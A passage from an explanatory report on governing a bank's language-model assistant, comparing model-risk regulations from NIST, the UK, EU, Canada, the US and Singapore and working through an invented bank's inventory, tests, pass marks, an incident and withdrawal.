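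| Mix of topics | Index above 0.25 | Write and run new tests |
| One severe error, such as a payment to the wrong person | A single case | Switch off that function the same day |

The first trigger is based on an accepted error rate of 1%, or about three wrong answers in 300. At that rate, eight or more wrong answers will occur by chance in only about 1% of weeks. If the rate has risen to 4%, the trigger will be met in about nine weeks out of ten. A rise to 2% would meet it in only about a quarter of weeks, so the bank should also add up the results over several weeks.

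The bank can stop using the model only if something else can take over. It can't count on going back to the previous model, because the vendor may have retired it. It could keep a second model tested and ready, or send customers to an ordinary search page and to staff, if it still employs enough people to answer them.

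## What regulators ask for and how an organisation meets it, 2023 to December 2026

Many organisations wouldn't plant errors, keep private tests or set withdrawal triggers without a regulator telling them to, though a careful bank could. Since 2023, regulators in several countries have published what they expect. They largely agree about good practice, but disagree about whether a language model belongs under the same rules as a credit score and about what should happen to a bank that ignores the advice.

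### The NIST framework and its generative AI profile

The US standards agency NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. The framework is voluntary and covers every industry. It divides risk management into four functions: govern (set policies and assign responsibility), map (describe the system's purpose and the people it could affect), measure (test the system) and manage (act on the results). NIST treats validity and reliability as the foundation for other qualities, such as fairness and explainability. The framework sets no pass marks because NIST leaves each organisation to decide how much risk to accept.

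In July 2024 NIST added a profile for generative AI, with 12 risks and more than 200 suggested actions. The risks include "confabulation", NIST's word for hallucination, and "human-AI configuration", which includes automation bias. The profile is a good checklist for a bank that doesn't know where to start, but a bank could document dozens of the actions without measuring how often its assistant is wrong.

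### SS1/23 in the United Kingdom

The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Model risk management principles for banks* (SS1/23, 2023) took effect in May 2024 for banks that use their own models to calculate capital requirements. The regulator defines a model as a quantitative method whose output can be qualitative, so a language model arguably counts as one.

The Prudential Regulation Authority expects each bank to make a senior manager responsible for model risk management as a whole. The board decides how much model risk to accept, including how much error. The bank puts each model in a tier based on its materiality and complexity, and the tier determines how closely validators examine it. A model that is hard to explain, or that may contain bias, can count as more complex. The regulator also expects a bank to satisfy itself that a vendor's model has passed validation as strict as the bank's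 own.

For models that adjust themselves, the regulator expects banks to test the combined effect of changes over time as well as each large change. If an automatic recalibration raised a model's estimates by 1% a month, no single change would seem worth reviewing, but after a year the estimates would be 13% higher.

### The EU AI Act's duties and their delay

The AI Act is a law, and breaking its rules on high-risk systems can lead to fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. High-risk systems include those that assess people's creditworthiness. A provider must manage risks throughout the system's life, use suitable data, keep technical documents, build in automatic logging and achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy. It must also test the system against measures and thresholds chosen in advance. The same rules also cover human oversight and the use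 of sensitive data to correct bias.

An organisation that uses a high-risk system has lighter duties. It must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, keep its logs for at least six months and tell people when it uses the system in decisions about them. A bank must also assess the effect on fundamental rights before it uses a credit-scoring system.

The invented bank's assistant is probably high-risk when it drafts loan decisions, but not when it answers questions about fees. Even then, customers must know that they are talking to a machine. The Act exempts some narrow preparatory tasks, but never a system that profiles people. A bank that turns a general-purpose system into a credit tool can become its provider under the Act and take on a provider's heavier duties, even if another company built the model.

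The high-risk rules were due to apply in August 2026, but amendments that year postponed them to December 2027 for uses such as credit and hiring and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The European Commission argued that companies need technical standards to show compliance, and that these were late. That was a real problem, but the delay also leaves loan applicants without these protections for another 16 months.

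### Canada's E-23

OSFI's guideline takes effect on 1 May 2027 and applies to every federally regulated financial institution in Canada, whatever kind of model it uses. According to OSFI's *Backgrounder*, the guideline doesn't prohibit any modelling approach.

When firms asked how its expectations for generative AI would differ from those for traditional models, OSFI replied that the principles do not vary with the type of algorithm. Firms also wanted permission to validate a vendor's update after it had gone live. OSFI refused a general grace period, but a bank may have an exceptions policy that allows limited use before validation is complete. If a vendor won't supply enough documentation, the bank is still responsible for getting it. For low-risk uses, such as summarising documents with ChatGPT, OSFI leaves the risk rating to the bank.

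If a vendor replaces a language model overnight, as Google did during a study by its own researchers, a Canadian bank will need either a tested alternative or an exception it has already documented.

### SR 26-2 in the United States

In April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced the 2011 guidance. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2, keeps effective challenge and the three elements of validation but relaxes much of the rest.

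| | 2011 guidance (SR 11-7) | 2026 guidance (SR 26-2) |
|---|---|---|
| Model risk | Adverse consequences, including damage to reputation | Adverse financial consequences |
| Simple spreadsheets | Singled out as prone to model risk | Outside the definition of a model |
| Frequency of review | At least once a year | Depends on the model and its use |
| Main audience | Banks in general | Banks with more than $30 billion in assets |
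| Ignoring the guidance | Supervisors could criticise the bank | No criticism for that alone |
| Generative and agentic AI | Not yet in use | Excluded |

The word "financial" in the new definition of model risk changes whose harm counts. Suppose a bank wrongly refuses a car loan that would have earned it $300. The bank loses that income, and the applicant may lose a job that she can't reach without a car. Only the bank's loss is clearly model risk under the new definition. Fair-lending and consumer laws still apply, but the new guidance does not mention bias.

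The Federal Reserve and OCC write that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism". In a footnote, they add that they may still act against illegal, unsafe or unsound practices that result from poor management of model risk. An examiner therefore can't object to a missing validation merely because the guidance recommends one, but can object if its absence makes the bank unsafe.

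How much this will change in practice is unclear. An opinion article, American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, points out that SR 11-7 was also called guidance, but the Government Accountability Office, a congressional watchdog, concluded that it was legally a rule. The article predicts that examiners will keep asking banks how they test and challenge generative AI. Other changes could reduce the pressure on banks. Law360's *OCC, FDIC Raise Bar For Examiners To Criticize Banks* reports new standards that direct examiners to focus on material financial risks rather than process and documentation. In October the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee urged regulators to scrap such limits on examiners because of AI-related risks, according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*.

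Supervisors can waste a bank's time on paperwork, but a missing validation looks like only a process problem until the model fails. JPMorgan's unapproved VaR models, for example, looked like a documentation problem.

### The excluded models and the missing request for information

The agencies left generative and agentic AI out of SR 26-2 because it is "novel and rapidly evolving", and told banks to use their own risk management to choose controls for it. The guidance still covers other AI models. At the invented bank, it covers the credit score but not the language model that turns the score into a draft decision.

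In April the OCC said the agencies would issue a request for information "in the near future" about model risk management and banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI. In July, CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) still described the request as planned. The agencies do not appear to have issued it by early December.

Meanwhile, examiners have been asking banks about AI. Tolomia (2026) cites a Reuters report that the OCC and the Federal Reserve now raise AI in every routine examination, mainly to find out what banks are doing. State agencies, which supervise about 79% of US banks, have gone further. In September, their umbrella group published questions, document lists and risk tiers for examiners (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*). By October, federal regulators were also stepping up efforts to contain AI risks,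 according to six people interviewed for *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026).

### Singapore's guidelines

The Monetary Authority of Singapore issued guidelines on AI risk management in October 2026, after consulting on a draft from November 2025. The draft applied to all financial institutions and all AI, including generative AI and agents. It called for an inventory of AI uses and a rating for each one based on its impact, its complexity and how far the institution relies on it. Uses with higher ratings would be subject to stricter controls on fairness, explanation, human oversight and testing.

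Singapore wrote guidelines specifically for AI, while Canada puts AI under its general rules for models. The Singaporean guidelines cover both a simple machine-learning credit score and a chatbot, but in the US, SR 26-2 covers only the credit score.

### The OCC's "Super Intelligence" framework

On 4 November the OCC published a framework to help its examiners evaluate banks' use of "Super Intelligence", or SI. The announcement, the OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), uses the administration's new name for AI, which covers ordinary AI and does not imply greater-than-human intelligence.

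The OCC groups 16 components under six pillars: purpose, risk, control, oversight, resilience and assurance. It suggests stronger controls where a system's failure or misuse would do more harm. It judges risk by the consequences, how much authority the system has and how much human oversight it has. A simple program that can start payments may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff write drafts. These criteria seem a better test than technical novelty, which was the reason SR 26-2 left out generative AI.

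Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) summarises the framework, under which banks may adapt the scope, frequency and independence of their checks to systems that give varying answers or that a vendor continuously updates. Monitoring may cover both average performance and rare events that could cause serious harm. Nearly every suggestion is worded with "may" or "could". Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that the OCC does not expect banks to use the framework to assess themselves. Many probably will anyway, because it lists what an examiner might ask about.

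The OCC also tells examiners not to treat SI as a separate category of risk, because it adds to risks that banks already manage. If the invented bank's assistant quotes a false fee, the bank has a compliance problem, and if it misses a debt, the bank has a credit problem. Existing teams know how to handle both. But when one language model runs in a dozen systems, its failures may appear in several departments' reports without anybody adding them up. The OCC says it doesn't mean to imply that banks must aggregate SI risk. For the models that SR 26-2 does cover, the agencies call it sound practice to look at risk in aggregate, and this seems at least as important for a shared language model.

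### How the instruments compare

| Instrument | Validation | Bias | Explanation | Human oversight | False output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST framework and profile (voluntary) | Test before and during use | Manage harmful bias | One of the qualities of trustworthy AI | Define people's roles; watch for over-reliance | Named as a risk, "confabulation" |
| SS1/23 | Independent; depth depends on tier | No inappropriate bias in development data | Poor explainability can raise the complexity rating | Responsible senior manager; analysis of overrides | No separate rule; board sets a tolerance for errors |
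| EU AI Act, high-risk systems (binding) | Tests against thresholds set in advance | Examine data for bias and correct it | Instructions for users; explanation for affected people | Required by design | "Appropriate" accuracy, with no figure |
| E-23 | Independent; depth depends on risk rating | Check data and outcomes | Depends on use and effect on customers | Extra controls for autonomous models | No separate rule; performance thresholds |
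| SR 26-2 (non-binding) | Usually before first use | Not mentioned | Interpretability measures are one option | Expert challenge of the model, not review of each output | Generative AI excluded |
| Singapore's 2025 draft | Depends on the rating of the use | Fairness controls | Depends on the rating of the use | Depends on the rating of the use | Generative AI included |
| OCC framework (for examiners) | Adapted to the use | Representative data; existing law | A factor in rating risk | Before or during use, depending on consequences | Monitor averages and rare, harmful events |

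None of these instruments sets a maximum hallucination rate, an acceptable gap between groups or a minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch. That is reasonable, since a limit that suits questions about opening hours would be far too lax for loan decisions. But without such limits, a bank can satisfy the wording of most of these instruments with weak tests.

### Whether generative AI needs its own rules

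Patrick Harker, a former president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, thinks examiners already have much of what they need to regulate AI (Harker (2026), in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*). The case for this view is strong. Inventories, independent reviewers and risk ratings work for any technology, and SR 11-7's warning about using a model for the wrong purpose applies to a chatbot at least as well as to a scorecard. Separate rules for language models would also force banks to argue about which rules cover each system. If a language model reads a pay slip and a scorecard makes the decision, the bank would need two reviews of one loan. And detailed rules for language models written in 2023 would by now address weaknesses that the leading models no longer have.

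Supporters of separate rules can reply that the old framework's main tests, especially backtesting, assume a fixed purpose and a measurable outcome, which language models often lack. An agent can also do damage before anyone reads its output, and guidance about estimates was not meant to address that danger. If a regulator only tells banks to apply existing principles, each bank can decide that its own weak test is enough. *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026) reports that state attorneys general want Congress to act, which is the opposite of what the federal agencies have done.

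The American Banker article on unanswered questions accepts that rigidly applying SR 11-7 to language models was slowing careful use, but objects to removing a framework without replacing it. Another American Banker opinion piece, *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, defends the exclusion, arguing that the technology is changing too fast for a fixed framework and that banks must still govern it.

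The two sides are partly talking about different things. The organisational half of model risk management (who owns a system, who may challenge it and who can stop it) transfers to generative AI with little change, but the testing half does not. OSFI's single framework therefore seems sounder than leaving a gap, but it would be more useful if OSFI added a short technical supplement on testing text and agents, which it could revise every year.

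### The bank assistant's inventory and risk tier

A governance plan that would satisfy most of these instruments starts, for the invented bank, with the inventory. OSFI expects each entry to give the model's version and origin, along with the kind of details SR 11-7 called for. A single entry called "AI assistant" would hide too much, so the bank makes three entries.

| | Credit score | Loan drafts | Customer answers |
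|---|---|---|---|
| Origin | Built by the bank | Vendor's language model, bank's prompt | Vendor's language model, bank's prompt |
| Depends on | Credit records | Credit score, document scanner | Policy documents, search software |
| Approved use | Personal loans | Drafts for an officer to review | Fees, accounts and repayments |
| Known limitation | Few past loans to farmers | Weak on photographed pay slips | Can't know of unpublished price changes |
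| Owner | Head of credit risk | Head of lending operations | Head of customer service |

Next, the bank rates each use. Suppose it scores the language model's two uses from 1 to 3 on how much harm an error does, how freely the system acts and how hard the result is to undo.

| | Harm | Freedom to act | Hard to undo | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Loan drafts | 3 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Customer answers | 2 | 3 | 1 | 6 |

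The totals are equal, but a wrongly refused mortgage is much worse than a wrong answer about a fee. Loan drafts score low for freedom to act because an officer signs them, and adding the scores lets that low score offset the harm score. The bank can avoid this by using the harm score to set a minimum tier, which puts loan drafts in the top tier. The low score for freedom to act assumes that officers read the drafts. If they sign without reading, the score should be 3.

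### Tests, pass marks and owners

The bank chooses a test and a pass mark for each concern before anyone sees the results. The figures below are examples, and another bank could justify different ones.

| Concern | Owner | Test before release | Pass mark | Trigger for a new review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validation | Head of model validation | 600 past loan files | At most 6 with an error that would change the decision | 6 or more such errors in a monthly sample of 200 |
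| Bias | Head of fair lending | 1,000 pairs of applications that differ only in signs of group | Gap in refusals within 3 points, allowing for chance | A new version fails the same test |
| Explainability | Head of credit policy | 200 drafted refusals, rerun with the stated problems corrected | Every reason is in the file; at least 90% of drafts change to approval | Any notice that cites a fact not in the file |
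| Human oversight | Head of lending operations | 100 planted errors | Officers find at least 80 | Officers find fewer than 70 |
| Hallucination | Head of customer service | Real questions, until there are 1,000 answers | At most 5 materially false or unsupported answers; at least 80% of questions answered | The weekly check of 300 answers finds 8 or more wrong |
| Reliability | Head of engineering | 200 questions in four wordings, each run twice | All eight answers acceptable for at least 190 questions | The vendor changes the model |

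The pass marks are stricter than the error rates the bank can claim afterwards. Five bad answers in 1,000 is a rate of 0.5%, but chance could have lowered the count, so the bank can say with 95% confidence only that the true rate is below about 1%. For the bias test, suppose the assistant refuses only the group B version in 30 pairs and only the group A version in 20. The gap is 1 percentage point, with a 95% confidence interval of about −0.4 to 2.4 points, so the assistant passes.

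Each owner has the authority to fix a problem but shouldn't assess her own work. For example, the head of lending operations is responsible for the share of planted errors that the officers catch, but the validators plant those errors. One executive is accountable for the whole assistant, as the Prudential Regulation Authority expects for model risk in general.

If each of six tests wrongly fails a good system 5% of the time and the results are independent, a good system has a 26% chance (1 − 0.95⁶) of failing at least one. Managers will therefore be tempted to rerun failed tests, which also gives bad systems more chances to pass. A bad system with a 20% chance of passing a test has a 67% chance of passing at least once in five attempts. The bank should record every attempt, use new cases each time and require an explanation of the failure before a retest.

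### Repairs that make another concern worse

Suppose the customer assistant gives too many false answers, so the bank raises the confidence the assistant must have before it replies. The bank looks at 1,000 questions from customers who write fluently in the bank's language and 1,000 from customers who don't.

| | Fluent: wrong | Fluent: declined | Less fluent: wrong | Less fluent: declined |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
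| Before | 20 | 50 | 40 | 80 |
| After | 8 | 120 | 10 | 300 |

False answers fall from 60 to 18, and the gap between the groups nearly disappears. This solves the problem for the head of customer service but creates one for the head of fair lending, because the assistant now turns away 30% of the less fluent customers and only 12% of the others. It also sends 290 more questions to staff, which takes 29 hours at six minutes each. If the same officers review loan drafts, they will have less time to find errors in them.

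Reducing bias can make validation harder. The bank might remove addresses from applications because the assistant treats applicants from some neighbourhoods worse than others. The assistant then can't detect when the address on a pay slip belongs to somebody else. It may be better to have ordinary software compare the addresses and give the assistant only the result.

Consistency also has drawbacks. If the bank switches off random choice of tokens, a customer who asks the same question twice is more likely to get the same answer. But if that answer is wrong, everyone who asks is likely to get it, and a detector that relies on disagreement between answers has nothing to measure unless the bank generates extra answers for it. Staying on an old version of the model keeps the test results valid, but the bank may miss out on a newer version that makes fewer errors.

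Explanations can also weaken oversight if an officer stops checking because the reason given is fluent. No single owner can settle these conflicts, because each sees mainly her own figure. The executive in charge has to decide which loss to accept, and the bank should rerun all six tests after any significant repair, not just the one that failed.

### Sign-off

The validators report their results to an approver who has no sales target that depends on the decision. OSFI allows a bank to approve a model despite known weaknesses if the bank has safeguards to compensate for them or can justify the use. If the assistant's only failure in testing is that it often misreads photographed pay slips, the approver could limit it to digital documents and have staff read the photographs.

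That restriction needs its own check, because applicants who send photographs will now wait longer for a decision, and they may work for small employers that still issue paper slips. The approver might accept the restriction only if staff handle those files within a day of the others.

SR 26-2 accepts that an urgent business need may justify using a model before validation is complete, if the bank informs the people concerned and limits or closely monitors its use. This exception is sensible for a bank whose old model has stopped working, but JPMorgan's traders would also have claimed an urgent need when they had broken their risk limit. The bank should therefore give every such approval an expiry date, and the system should switch off if validation isn't finished by then.

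### An incident

Suppose the bank changes the document scanner in its app, and the new scanner drops the second page of some bank statements. The language model hasn't changed, so the vendor has nothing to announce. Over six working days the assistant drafts 1,200 loan decisions. In 120 of them it leaves out a debt that was on a missing page. Officers notice 48 of these omissions, and the other 72 decisions go out without the debt.

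An officer reports the pattern, and the duty manager stops all drafting. Engineers save the logs and find the cause through the inventory, which lists the scanner as something the drafts depend on. Staff recheck all 1,200 files, including those that seemed fine, because a lost page may have listed income as well as debts. For 50 of the 72 applicants, the decision would have been the same. The other 22 got loans that the bank would have refused or made smaller.

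The bank should tell those 22 borrowers and offer to reduce their repayments or let them cancel without a fee. It shouldn't demand the money back at once, because the bank made the mistake. It then adds multi-page statements to the test files, and from then on runs the same tests for a change to the scanner as for a change to the model.

If all 22 borrowers keep paying, perhaps by cutting back on food or heating, the bank loses nothing. This would be hard to call a model-risk event under SR 26-2's definition, which is a good reason for the bank to include harm to customers in its own incident records.

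### Withdrawal

The bank may retire the assistant because it fails too often, the vendor ends support or something better is available. OSFI expects the bank to keep the old model and its documents for a set period, but a bank that rents its language model usually can't keep a copy. If an applicant challenges a refusal a year later, there may be no way to run the old version again.

The bank therefore needs a full log from the day of the decision, including the officer's changes and the reasons sent to the applicant. US lenders must generally keep records of a consumer's credit application for 25 months after telling the applicant the decision. The bank should check that its contract doesn't let the vendor delete the logs sooner, and should copy all of them before closing the account.
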